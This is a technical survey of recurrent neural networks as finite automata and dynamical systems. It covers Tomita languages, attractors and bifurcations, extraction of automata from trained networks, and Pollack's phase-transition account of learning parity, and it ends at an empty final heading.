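# Recurrent neural networks as dynamical systems: attractors, counting and automata from 1989 to 2026

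## Recurrent networks as automata and as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The vector has a fixed length, and earlier elements can affect later outputs only through it. From about 1989 researchers trained such networks on strings of symbols from small artificial languages, where they knew the right answer for strings of any length, and then examined the hidden states. Researchers have since described what they found in two competing ways. In the first, the network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. In the second, it is a dynamical system, in which a point moves through a continuous space under a fixed rule, and researchers study where the point comes to rest, circles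 or drifts away.

### How a recurrent network reads a string

The network usually receives each symbol as a one-hot vector. For an alphabet of L symbols, it has L input units, and when the k-th symbol arrives, the k-th unit is 1 and the others are 0. The network starts from a fixed hidden state h₀ and computes a new hidden state from the old one and each incoming symbol. After the last symbol, a linear threshold on the hidden state determines whether the network accepts or rejects the string.

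Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, fed the pattern on the hidden units back to those same units. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland describe the mechanism concretely: the network copies its hidden pattern into a set of "context units" and reads them together with the next symbol. This is the simple recurrent network, and its update formula is

hₜ = φ(U xₜ + V hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the coded symbol, U and V are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants (the biases), and φ is a squashing function applied to each unit separately. φ is usually tanh, which keeps every unit between −1 and 1, or the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keeps it between 0 and 1.

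The second-order network has weights that multiply the hidden state by the input. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata*, unit i follows

hᵢ(t) = φ( Σⱼₖ Wₖᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1) xₖ(t) + bᵢ )

With one-hot coding, the terms of the sum for all symbols except the current symbol k are zero, so the second-order network computes φ(Wₖ hₜ₋₁ + b), where Wₖ is a matrix used only for that symbol. The simple recurrent network computes φ(V hₜ₋₁ + uₖ + b), where uₖ is the k-th column of U. All symbols share the matrix V, and each adds only its own shift. With ten hidden units and two symbols, the simple recurrent network has 130 adjustable parameters and the second-order network has 210.

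In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues argued that second-order networks suit automata because they map a pair of state and symbol directly to a next state. They had only limited evidence that these networks also learn more easily, from unpublished comparisons and from preliminary runs in which additive networks converged less often and more slowly.

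### Finite automata, regular languages and the Tomita languages

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It starts in q₀, changes state according to δ as it reads each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. An automaton that accepts binary strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged, a 1 switches it, and "even" is both the start state and the only accepting state. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) note in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* that Kleene and Minsky worked on finite automata in 1956 partly as a discrete model of early neural networks.

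The languages that finite automata recognize are the regular languages. The standard example of a simple language outside this class is n a's followed by n b's. An automaton with k states that reads up to k a's must be in the same state after two different numbers of them, say i and j. It therefore accepts both i a's followed by i b's and j a's followed by i b's, or rejects both, although only the first string is in the language. An automaton can recognize this language if it also has a stack, a memory that grows with the string and is read from the top. The languages recognizable with a stack are the context-free languages.

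Most of the experiments on regular languages use a set of seven that Tomita published in 1982 to test a program that found automata by hill-climbing. The program made random changes to a nine-state automaton and kept those that classified more of the example strings correctly.

| No. | Strings in the language | States in the smallest automaton | How many strings of length n belong |
|---|---|---|---|
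| 1 | only 1s | 2 | one |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | one if n is even, otherwise none |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s directly after an odd run of 1s | 5 | a share that shrinks towards zero |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | a share that shrinks towards zero |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | half if n is even, otherwise none |
| 6 | number of 1s minus number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | about a third |
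| 7 | a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 | roughly n³/6 |

The state counts include a "trap" state, a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves once it enters. Papers that omit it report one state fewer for some of the languages. Definitions of the languages also vary slightly. For example, *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991) lists the fifth language as "pairwise, an even sum of 01's and 10's", while later papers use the wording in the table, which agrees with Tomita's own example strings.

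The last column matters for learning. Wang and colleagues sort the languages by how evenly the accepted and rejected strings balance, and argue that the balanced ones, 5 and 6, are the hardest. In those two, changing any single symbol of an accepted string makes it a rejected one, so a learner must attend to every symbol. Pollack attributed the difficulty to Tomita's examples, which are few and oddly chosen. The first language has eight accepted and eight rejected strings, and the second has five and ten. A learner that fits so few strings may well have found a different language. Despite these criticisms, the experiments in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) still use Tomita's languages as the standard benchmark.

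### The vocabulary of dynamical systems

The state space is the set of all values the hidden state can take, which for N tanh units is the open cube (−1, 1)ᴺ. Fixing the input symbol a turns the update formula into a function from this space to itself, called the input map of a, which takes each hidden state to the next. The network reads a string by applying the input maps in the order of the string's symbols, and the successive hidden states form a trajectory. Mathematicians call a set of maps applied in any order an iterated function system. Tino, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks one input map at a time by presenting the same symbol repeatedly and recording where the hidden state went.

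It may go to a fixed point, a state p that the map leaves unchanged: f(p) = p. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable otherwise. Linearization decides which. It replaces the map near p by its matrix of first derivatives J, so that for a small displacement e

f(p + e) ≈ p + J e

In a network with tanh units and weight matrix W for the symbol in question, J has entries Jᵢⱼ = (1 − pᵢ²) Wᵢⱼ, because the slope of tanh is one minus the square of its value. After n steps the displacement e becomes about Jⁿe, so whether it grows or shrinks depends on the eigenvalues of J, the factors by which J stretches or shrinks vectors along its characteristic directions. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, the displacement shrinks to zero and p is stable. If some are below 1 and others above, p is a saddle point, which attracts along some directions and repels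 along others.

The hidden state may also end up in a limit cycle, a sequence of states that repeats forever. Each state in a cycle of length q is a fixed point of the map applied q times, so the eigenvalue test also applies to cycles. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. Stable fixed points and stable cycles are simple attractors, while chaotic systems have much more complicated ones. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states whose trajectories end at it. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points or cycles caused by a small change in the weights. Training changes weights in small steps, so a network can pass through several bifurcations.

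Tino and colleagues used these terms to describe automata geometrically. They trained a second-order network with two recurrent units on a machine with states A, B and C, in which the symbol a leaves A and C unchanged, while b swaps A and B and leaves C unchanged. After training, the input map for a had a stable fixed point in each of the regions of hidden states that represented A and C. The map for b had a stable fixed point in C's region and a stable cycle that alternated between the regions of A and B. In a second experiment, with three units, one symbol moved the machine through a ring of five states, and the network represented this ring as a stable cycle of length five. A loop from a state to itself thus appeared as a stable fixed point, and a ring of states as a stable limit cycle. Both networks were very small, and the machines were simple.

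### A parity network with a single unit

The even-or-odd automaton fits into one tanh unit. Let x be its value, start at x = 0.5, and give the two symbols the input maps

symbol 0: x → tanh(gx)  symbol 1: x → tanh(−gx)

with a positive number g, the gain. The network accepts if x ends above 0. This is the smallest case of the network in Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, which has a separate weight matrix for each symbol; here the matrices are the single numbers g and −g, and the biases are zero. A simple recurrent network with one unit could not do the job. Its two maps share the weight on x, so either both keep the order of any two states or both reverse it, and parity needs one map of each kind. With more units the additive network manages, for example with one unit for every pair of automaton state and symbol.

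Because tanh(−v) = −tanh(v), a 1 has the same effect as a 0 followed by a change of sign. The sign of x therefore records the parity of the 1s so far, and the size of x depends only on how many symbols have gone by. The string 1011 gives:

| Symbol read | 1s so far | x at g = 2 | x at g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.76 | −0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
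| 1 | 3 | −0.96 | −0.28 |

In the first case, g = 2, the equation x = tanh(2x) has three solutions: 0 and approximately ±0.96. At ±0.96 the slope is 2(1 − 0.96²), about 0.17, so a small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. At 0 the slope is 2, so small errors double. The map for input 0 therefore has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The map for input 1 sends 0.96 to −0.96 and back, a stable limit cycle of length two. If x is at least 0.45 in size before a step, it is at least 0.71 after it, so an error of up to 0.26 at every step never changes the sign. For practical purposes, the network is the two-state automaton, with 0.96 for "even" and −0.96 for "odd".

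At g = 0.9 both maps are contractions, meaning that each step reduces the distance between any two states to at most 0.9 times what it was. Both have a single fixed point at 0, which attracts every state. In exact arithmetic the sign of x is still correct for strings of any length, because x shrinks without ever reaching 0. But the "even" and "odd" states get closer together, and after 35 symbols x is smaller than 0.01 in size. If training had left the threshold at 0.01 instead of 0, an error that would do no harm at g = 2, the network would reject every string of 35 symbols or more. It would then accept only a finite set of strings, which is still a regular language, but the smallest automaton for it has 69 states, while parity needs two. Noise does similar damage. Errors of 0.001 per step can build up to almost 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, and by the fortieth symbol the signal has shrunk to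 0.006. Both networks score perfectly on strings of up to ten symbols, so tests on those strings would not reveal these problems.

The behaviour changes at g = 1. For positive x, the curve tanh(gx) starts at 0 with slope g and bends downwards, so it meets the line y = x again only if g > 1. When g is below 1, 0 is the only fixed point, and it is stable. When g rises above 1, 0 becomes unstable and two new stable fixed points appear, near ±0.50 at g = 1.1 and further out as g grows. The map for the symbol 1 has slope −g at 0, and its two-step cycle also appears when g passes 1. At exactly g = 1, x still drifts to 0 from any starting value, but very slowly, and is about 0.12 after a hundred symbols. Pollack observed a jump of this kind in a parity network during training, between one pass through the examples and the next.

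### When is a trained network an automaton?

Tino and colleagues give an exact criterion for when a network behaves as a finite automaton. Two hidden states are equivalent if every possible continuation of the string produces the same outputs from both. If the states the network can reach fall into finitely many groups of equivalent states, some finite automaton gives the same answer as the network on every string. By this criterion, the one-unit network with its threshold at 0 is a two-state automaton at both g = 0.9 and g = 2. But the criterion assumes perfect arithmetic. If each step carries a small error, the two groups stay separate only at gains above 1, where attractors hold them in place. Casey, whose independent work Tino and colleagues report, proved more generally that if a network recognizes a regular language despite noise, every loop in the automaton has a corresponding attractor.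 *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) attributes the failures of trained networks on long strings to states that lack this stability.

The hidden states may also not fall into a finite number of groups. A single real number that halves at every a and doubles at every b returns to its starting value exactly when the string has equally many a's and b's, which no finite automaton can check for strings of every length. Blair and Pollack found signs of non-regular behaviour in networks they had trained only on Tomita's strings. Grouping such a network's hidden states into a finite number of clusters still yields an automaton, which may agree with the network on every string tested. So for any trained network, it remains to be settled whether it is an automaton, and stays one on long strings and with imprecise arithmetic, or whether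 only the dynamical description fits.

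## Reading automata out of trained networks, 1989–1992

Researchers had theoretical reasons to expect automata inside trained networks. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) traces the idea to the model neurons that McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943, which output only 0 or 1. A network of N such neurons has at most 2ᴺ hidden states, and the current state and input symbol determine the next state, so the network is a finite automaton. Kleene showed that such networks and finite automata are equivalent, and Minsky showed how to build a network that behaves as a finite automaton.

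The networks of 1990 had smooth units that can take any value between their extremes, so the old argument was no longer conclusive, but it still made automata a natural guess. A smooth unit with large weights behaves almost like a threshold unit, and the training strings came from automata. To classify such strings correctly, a network must reach different hidden states after two beginnings whenever adding the same ending to both can give strings with different labels. An automaton's states record the same distinctions. Giles and colleagues added that any finite set of labelled strings fits some regular language, so there is always an automaton that classifies the training set correctly.

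Psychologists were the first to look closely at the hidden states. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) used a small grammar that Reber had devised for experiments on human learning. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows, and each path from the start node to the end node spells a string such as TXS or PTVV. Each of its five letters appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may follow. The researchers trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter, using 60,000 strings with an average length of seven. The trained network classified all 70,000 random test strings correctly as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters. When the researchers grouped the hidden states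 by similarity, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, regardless of which letter the network had just read. Within each group, however, the states formed smaller groups according to the path that had led to the node, whereas an automaton's states do not contain this information.

The match between clusters and nodes also depended on the network's size. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, repeated the experiment with 15 hidden units. The network still performed perfectly, but its hidden states no longer formed one cluster per node. They called the close match in the three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule". Inspecting clusters could therefore suggest an automaton, but could not produce one when several clusters stood for the same node.

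### The grid procedure

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned the inspection of trained networks into a procedure that returns a complete automaton. The procedure needs only the trained weights and the initial hidden state, and works for any recurrent network that runs in discrete steps.

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. This cuts the state space into boxes, or cells.
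2. Take the initial hidden state. Its cell becomes the start state of the automaton, and the hidden state itself goes on file as the representative of that cell.
3. Apply the input map of each symbol to the representative and find the cell in which each result falls.
4. If the cell is new, add a state to the automaton and file the result as its representative. If the cell is already known, record only the transition and throw the result away.
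5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each new state in order of discovery, so that the search covers all strings of length one, then those of length two, and so on (a breadth-first search).
6. Mark a state as accepting if the network accepts at its representative.
7. When every state has a transition for every symbol, minimize the automaton. Start with two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Split any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, and continue until no group splits. Each remaining group is one state of the smallest equivalent automaton.

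N units give qᴺ cells, so eight units give 256 cells at q = 2 and 100 million at q = 10. The search always ends because the number of cells is finite, and it is usually short because it enters only cells that some string reaches. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) gives an example with two units and q = 3. The search enters six of the nine cells, and minimization reduces these six states to the four-state automaton that accepts strings without 000.

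The one-unit parity network illustrates the whole procedure. It applies x → tanh(2x) for the symbol 0 and x → tanh(−2x) for the symbol 1, starting at 0.5. At q = 2 the cells are the negative and positive halves of the range, and the start value lies in the positive cell. Reading 0 gives 0.76, which is in the same cell, and reading 1 gives −0.76, which adds the negative cell as a second state. From −0.76, a 0 leads to −0.91 and a 1 to 0.91, both in cells already found. The search ends with two states and the correct transitions, and the automaton needs no minimization.

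At q = 10 each cell is 0.2 wide, and the search finds five states:

| State | Cell | Representative | After 0 | After 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | B | C | yes |
| B | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.76 | D | E | yes |
| C | −0.8 to −0.6 | −0.76 | E | D | no |
| D | 0.8 to 1 | 0.91 | D | E | yes |
| E | −1 to −0.8 | −0.91 | E | D | no |

The extra states are stages on the way to the stable values near ±0.96. Minimization begins with the groups {A, B, D} and {C, E}. A 0 keeps every state in its own group and a 1 moves every state to the other, so neither group splits, and the result is again the two-state parity automaton. Minimization can likewise merge separate clusters of hidden states that represent the same grammar node in a larger network.

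### Choosing q

In larger networks, different values of q can give different automata even after minimization, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing among them. Giles and colleagues extracted automata with several values of q, starting at 2, from networks of different sizes and with different initial weights, then chose a small automaton that appeared repeatedly. Omlin and Giles proposed the simpler rule of raising q from 2 and stopping at the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. This rule requires no test strings, and in all their experiments the automaton it picked had the fewest states of those that fitted the training set.

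### Training on an unknown grammar

Giles and colleagues tested extraction on a language they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state automaton, which they looked at only after making their guess. They trained second-order networks to accept or reject whole strings, using one of the hidden units as the output. A special symbol at the end of each string gave the network one more step to compute its output.

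The training method, real-time recurrent learning, carries forward the derivative of every unit with respect to every weight along with the hidden state, so it can compute the full gradient of the error at the end of the string without going back through it. Storing these derivatives takes memory. A network with ten units and three input symbols has 300 weights and 3,000 derivatives. Training began on a small part of the 1,000 strings, taken in alphabetical order. Whenever the network had learned the current set or used up 1,000 passes, the set grew by ten strings that the network still got wrong.

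They trained two networks with ten units and two with six, and three of the four learned the whole training set. One ten-unit network at q = 2 and the six-unit network that learned the set, at q = 2, 3 and 4, all gave the same ten-state automaton. They chose this automaton, which was the one the program had generated. When tested on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks usually made errors on less than 1% of them. The extracted automaton makes no errors on strings of any length.

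Each of the other values of q gave a different automaton, usually with more than 100 states after minimization. Giles and colleagues also extracted automata from a four-unit network throughout its training on a simpler language, the fourth of Tomita's. The number of states first rose and then fell, and once the network had learned the language, every q they tried gave four states after minimization. For the ten-state language, by contrast, they found the correct automaton by using coarse grids and preferring small automata that recur.

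Omlin and Giles measured the effect on a larger scale, though again with a single random ten-state language. They trained 25 networks with eight units on each of five training sets, extracted automata with q from 2 to 10, and kept those that fitted the training set. The table gives the average error on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

| Training strings | Network | Automaton from the smallest q that fits | Automata from larger q that fit |
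|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the coarsest automaton was wrong about once in 5,000 strings, while the network it came from was wrong about once in 22. Extraction did not help much when the network had learned little. With 50 or 100 training strings, all the error rates were near or above 40%. Omlin and Giles write that the automaton with the smallest q always did best, but their averages for 50 strings do not quite support this. Automata from finer grids made almost as many errors as the networks, so they may have reproduced the networks' faults along with the language.

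### Why the automaton can beat its network

The improvement comes from step 4, which replaces every hidden state that falls in a known cell with that cell's representative. This keeps small errors from building up in the automaton. In the network they carry over from step to step, and on long strings the hidden states can drift out of the regions that correspond to automaton states.

The parity network with gain 0.9 and threshold 0.01 fails on strings of 35 symbols or more. At q = 2, the search stops before it reaches strings that long. It stores 0.5 as the state for the positive cell and −0.42 for the negative one, finds that all further transitions lead back to these two cells, and returns the correct parity automaton. Because this automaton is also correct on the long strings where the network fails, it is better than the network at parity but a false description of it.

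Giles and colleagues proposed using the network to find an automaton that could then replace the network. They also took the extracted automaton as a good indication of how well the network had learned. An automaton that gets the language right is enough for the first purpose, even if it doesn't describe the network faithfully, but the second purpose requires a faithful description.

Omlin and Giles hypothesize that clusters of hidden states correspond to the states of an automaton that the network has learned. The grid procedure relies on a more specific assumption, that hidden states in the same cell behave alike. If any two reachable states in a cell always lead to the same next cell on the same input, and the network either accepts both or rejects both, then the automaton and the network agree on every string. The parity network with gain 2 and threshold 0 meets this condition at q =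 2. The parity network with gain 0.9 and threshold 0.01 does not, because its positive cell contains both 0.5, which the network accepts, and 0.005, which it rejects. The procedure cannot detect this difference because it examines only one hidden state per cell. Kolen criticized this assumption from 1993 on.

In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn checked the automata they extracted for conflicts. They recorded a network's hidden states on a set of strings, made a histogram of each unit's values, cut the range midway between neighbouring peaks, and read off the transitions between the resulting states. If the same state and symbol led to two different next states, they merged the two by moving or removing cuts. If a state was accepting after one string and rejecting after another, they split it. They acknowledged that if no set of cuts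 removed all the conflicts, the network might not correspond to any finite automaton.

Watrous and Kuhn trained networks with three state units on Tomita's seven languages, using Tomita's examples and five random starts for each language. Two networks for each of the first two languages classified all strings of up to ten symbols correctly, but no network for the other five languages got more than 78% right. Tomita's examples include nearly all the short strings that belong to languages 1 and 2 but only a small share of those in the others, so Pollack's complaint about the examples probably applies here too. When they trained on a random tenth of all short strings for language 4, one of the five networks was perfect on the test and the other four scored between 92% and nearly 100%.

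They extracted a correct automaton from every network that made no errors on strings of up to ten symbols. They used a simplified version of the procedure, which treats two hidden states as the same if they differ by less than a tolerance on every unit, and adjusted the tolerance until the conflicts disappeared. For languages 1 and 2, the tolerances that worked ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. One of these networks, trained on the language of strings of 1s, made no errors on strings of up to 15 symbols, but on a string of 100 1s its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol, and it did not accept the string. The automaton extracted from it was still correct, because the check for conflicts covers only the strings that the experimenter records.

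## Pollack's dynamical recognizers and sudden learning, 1990–1991

Watrous and Kuhn's network for strings of 1s made no errors up to 15 symbols but failed on a string of 100. Testing on short strings cannot distinguish such a network from a correct one. In *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack instead saved a network's weights after every pass through its examples and tested each saved version on long strings. Midway through training, the network's behavior on these strings changed suddenly. His longer 1991 paper placed this finding within a general definition of dynamical recognizers.

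### A space in place of a table

Pollack built his definition of a dynamical recognizer by analogy with the finite automaton, part for part.

| Finite automaton | Dynamical recognizer |
|---|---|
| a finite set of states Q with a start state q₀ | a region Z of k-dimensional space with a start point z(0) |
| an alphabet Σ | an alphabet Σ |
| a table δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol | a set Ω of transformations of Z, one for each symbol |
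| a set F of accepting states | a decision function G that gives 1 or 0 for each point of Z |

The transformations are the network's input maps, and the recognizer accepts a string if G gives 1 at the final point.

Every finite automaton can be written as a dynamical recognizer. The space has one dimension per state, and each state is the vector with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere. Each symbol is a matrix of 0s and 1s that moves these vectors according to the automaton's transition table. For parity, "even" is (1, 0) and "odd" is (0, 1), the symbol 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and the symbol 1 swaps its two entries. Some dynamical recognizers are not finite automata, because Z may contain infinitely many points. For example, Pollack gave a recognizer for balanced parentheses that works by halving and doubling one number.

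Pollack limited the power of both the transformations Ω and the decision function G, because either could otherwise do all the computing by itself and the definition would be empty. Limiting the transformations alone is not enough. For example, a recognizer could start at 1/2, with the symbol 0 sending z to z/3 and the symbol 1 sending z to (z + 2)/3. These maps are simple, but each string ends at a different number. An unlimited decision function could then pick out the numbers for any language, and the maps would only store the string. Pollack therefore allowed G to be no stronger than an ordinary output unit, which divides the space with a flat boundary or marks off one convex region. The transformations then have to put the states for accepted strings on one side of that boundary or inside that region, so the arrangement of the hidden states explains how the network recognizes the language.

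### The cascaded network and the backspace

Pollack's network consists of two smaller ones. The function network reads the current symbol and computes the next state. It has no fixed weights. A second, linear network, the context network, reads the previous state and outputs the weights that the function network will use for this one step:

wᵢⱼ(t) = Σₖ wᵢⱼₖ zₖ(t−1)

zᵢ(t) = g( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t) yⱼ(t) )

Here y is the coded symbol, z the state, and g the logistic function. Training changes only the weights wᵢⱼₖ. Substituting the first line into the second gives products of state and input, so this "sequential cascaded network" is a second-order network in another form. All state values start at 0.5. One output, the accept unit, indicates whether the network accepts the string, and the others feed back as the state. Acceptance therefore depends on the last symbol and the state just before it.

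For training, a teacher can say whether the network should accept a string, but not what the state units should hold along the way. In earlier work Pollack had supplied complete target states. That did no harm for parity, where the answer is the state, but in general it demanded too much. Unrolling the network over the whole string was the known alternative, and he thought it had had only modest success, probably because the copies of a weight at different steps ask for conflicting changes. His own method, the "backspace", unrolls the network once:

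1. Run the string and compare the accept unit with its target.
2. Correct the accept unit's weights, using the last symbol and the state before it.
3. Work out how the error depends on each state unit one step before the end.
4. Correct the state units' weights as if that step had been the last, using the next-to-last symbol and the state before that.

Each weight therefore gets one correction per string, and that correction ignores how earlier steps in the string contributed to the error. Giles and colleagues instead computed the full gradient over the string. The backspace takes little computation and avoids the conflicts, but it gives training no direct information about whether the network will preserve a distinction for a hundred more steps.

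### Parity, epoch by epoch

The parity network had one input unit and a bias, two state units and a bias, and three outputs (the two state units and the accept unit), for a total of 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 weights. Pollack trained it to accept strings with an odd number of 1s. The training set contained 13 of the 62 strings of one to five symbols, seven to accept and six to reject. Only three of the 13 consisted entirely of 1s: 1, 11 and 111.

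Pollack tested the network on longer strings of 1s, which were the most likely to make it fail because every 1 should change its state. He ran the saved weights from each of about 200 epochs (passes through the examples) on the first 25 of these strings, and examined three versions in more detail with the first 100. At the start of training, the network gave much the same output for every string of 1s longer than one symbol. Between epochs 60 and 80, it became better at separating the short ones. At epoch 84, it could tell its training strings apart, but as the strings of 1s grew longer, its output still settled at about 0.6 for both odd and even lengths. At epoch 85, the output kept alternating between two slightly different values. With more training, the two values moved far enough apart for a threshold to separate them easily. The final network also passed tests on much longer strings,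 whose lengths Pollack did not give.

Pollack had expected the network to learn "exclusive or" with a feedback connection, since the new parity is the exclusive or of the old parity and the input. An approximation of that function is not good enough. Suppose the network returns 0.8 where the exact answer is 1 and 0.2 where it is 0, the margin at which he stopped training, and interpolates linearly between them. An input of 1 then changes the old value p to 0.8 − 0.6p. Starting from 0, successive 1s produce 0.80, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.48, approaching 0.5. The first three values correspond to the strings in the training set, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies them correctly. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step, and after ten 1s it is 0.003.

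The slope of this map is −0.6, so the oscillation dies out. If the slope were steeper than −1, the oscillation would grow until the logistic function flattened, leaving a limit cycle. A cycle of length two that starts small and then widens, as Pollack's did, is the usual sign of an eigenvalue passing −1, the same event as the gain passing 1 in the one-unit parity network. The training error changes smoothly through this point, because the outputs for strings of up to five symbols are smooth functions of the weights. A steeper map separates 11 from 111 a little better both before and after the crossing. No finite set of examples makes the crossing necessary, since a slow enough decay would satisfy all of them.

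Pollack called the event a phase transition and said that before it the network is "in principle not capable" of the task. That is slightly too strong. A network whose oscillation dies out, like the one-unit network with a gain of 0.9, could still classify every string of 1s correctly if its arithmetic were exact and its threshold perfectly placed, though no real network meets those conditions.

The term "phase transition" fits rather well. In physics, a phase transition is strictly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Here the change is sharp only for infinitely long strings, while the response to any particular string varies smoothly with the weights. In the limit of long strings, the gap between the responses to odd and even lengths is zero up to the crossing and then grows, steeply at first. In the one-unit network, the cycle already sits at ±0.17 when the gain is 1.01. Magnetism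 appears in a similar way as iron cools, so the closest analogy is a continuous transition, not an abrupt one like freezing.

Pollack also compared the change to a flash of insight and to evolution in bursts, but those comparisons rest only on the shape of one network's curve. Testing with strings of 1s does not show whether the network remembers parity through a long run of 0s, which requires the map for input 0 to have two stable fixed points. Blair and Pollack later saw a different network become regular within a single epoch, so sudden change was not unique to the parity run.

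### Bifurcations that training has to cross

Tino and colleagues gave a general reason to expect such events. Training starts from small random weights, and with small weights each input map has a single attractor that draws in every state. To act as an automaton with several states, a network needs several basins to keep them apart, so it must pass through bifurcations as it learns.

For two state units u and v they worked out what the typical one looks like. If each unit excites itself and inhibits the other, the input map is

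u → g(αu + βv)  v → g(γu + δv)

with α and δ positive and β and γ negative. The fixed points are the crossings of two curves, one for each equation. The first curve falls steadily as long as α is below 4. Above 4 it develops a rising stretch in the middle, and it bends further as α grows; the second curve does the same with δ. When one bend pushes into the other curve, the two first touch and then cross at two new points. One of these, where both curves fall, can be a stable fixed point. The other, where one rises and the other falls, is a saddle point. This paired creation is a saddle-node bifurcation, and run backwards it destroys the pair.

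Tino and colleagues observed attractors both appearing and disappearing during training. They trained a network with two state units on a machine with four states in a row, in which the symbol a leaves every state unchanged and b moves to the next. Early in training the map for a had one stable fixed point, later two, then three for a while, and then two again after one merged with a saddle point and vanished. The remaining two represented the first and last states. The two middle states had no attractors, but the network still reproduced its training set perfectly because it placed them close to the boundary between the two basins of attraction. From there, repeated a's moved the hidden state slowly towards the saddle point on that boundary and then away from it. It moved so little that the outputs stayed correct for up to five a's, but the network failed on longer runs. With three state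 units, the network formed all four attractors and generalized correctly.

Pollack's kind of failure also occurs with loops. In both cases, a slow approach to the wrong limit looks like memory on short strings.

In Pollack's bifurcation, the limit cycle grew out of the old fixed point, so the long-run output changed continuously. In a saddle-node bifurcation, an attractor can vanish while the hidden state is on it, and the state must then move to another attractor, possibly far away. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) credits Doya's *Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks* (1992) with first pointing out that this can happen during training, even in a network with a single sigmoid unit. The loss may jump, and in some cases no path leads to the desired output.

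A tanh unit with the update x → tanh(2x + b) shows both effects. Start it at −0.96, let it run until it settles, and raise the bias b:

| b | x settles at | Change in that value per unit change in b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | −0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.53 | −0.74 | 5.2 |
| 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Near b = 0.533 the lower fixed point meets an unstable one at −0.71 and both disappear. Just before that, the gradient grows without limit, so an ordinary training step may become huge. Just after it, the gradient is too small to be much use for moving b back. Because the unit has no stable value between −0.71 and 0.71 for any b, training b towards a target of −0.5 on long strings can never succeed. These problems are hard to see on short strings. At b = 0.54, for example, the unit needs about forty steps to change sign, so a training set of ten-symbol strings would show nothing unusual.

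Eisenmann and colleagues proved theorems formalizing the observation for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). Such a network is linear within each region of its state space, and its attractors can change in ways that do not occur in smooth networks. If a stable fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity while one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, the gradient of the loss tends to infinity. If the fixed point or cycle bifurcates when it collides with a border between two linear regions, the gradient tends to zero.

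They then trained a small network to reproduce a cycle of length 16, varying only two parameters so that they could map the bifurcations. The loss jumped where the training path crossed the bifurcation curves. In a network with 272 parameters, trained on recordings from a rodent neuron, they traced one steep jump to a bifurcation that sent the state towards minus infinity and erased behaviour the network had already learned. Earlier evidence had been mixed. By their account, one group had looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and failed to find it. The proofs establish the link only for particular bifurcations in this one family of networks, which does not include sigmoid networks such as Pollack's.

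They also proved that generalized teacher forcing, a training method, can avoid the gradient explosion. At each training step, it replaces a fraction α of the network's state with a state inferred from the data. If the norms of the two weight matrices add up to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the escape to infinity, because the mixing leaves only the fraction 1 − α of any deviation, and (1 − α)r is then below 1. For r = 2, α must exceed one half. The bifurcations in this work mostly hinder training, whereas Pollack's network could not have learned parity without one.

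### Parity again, with a hundred units

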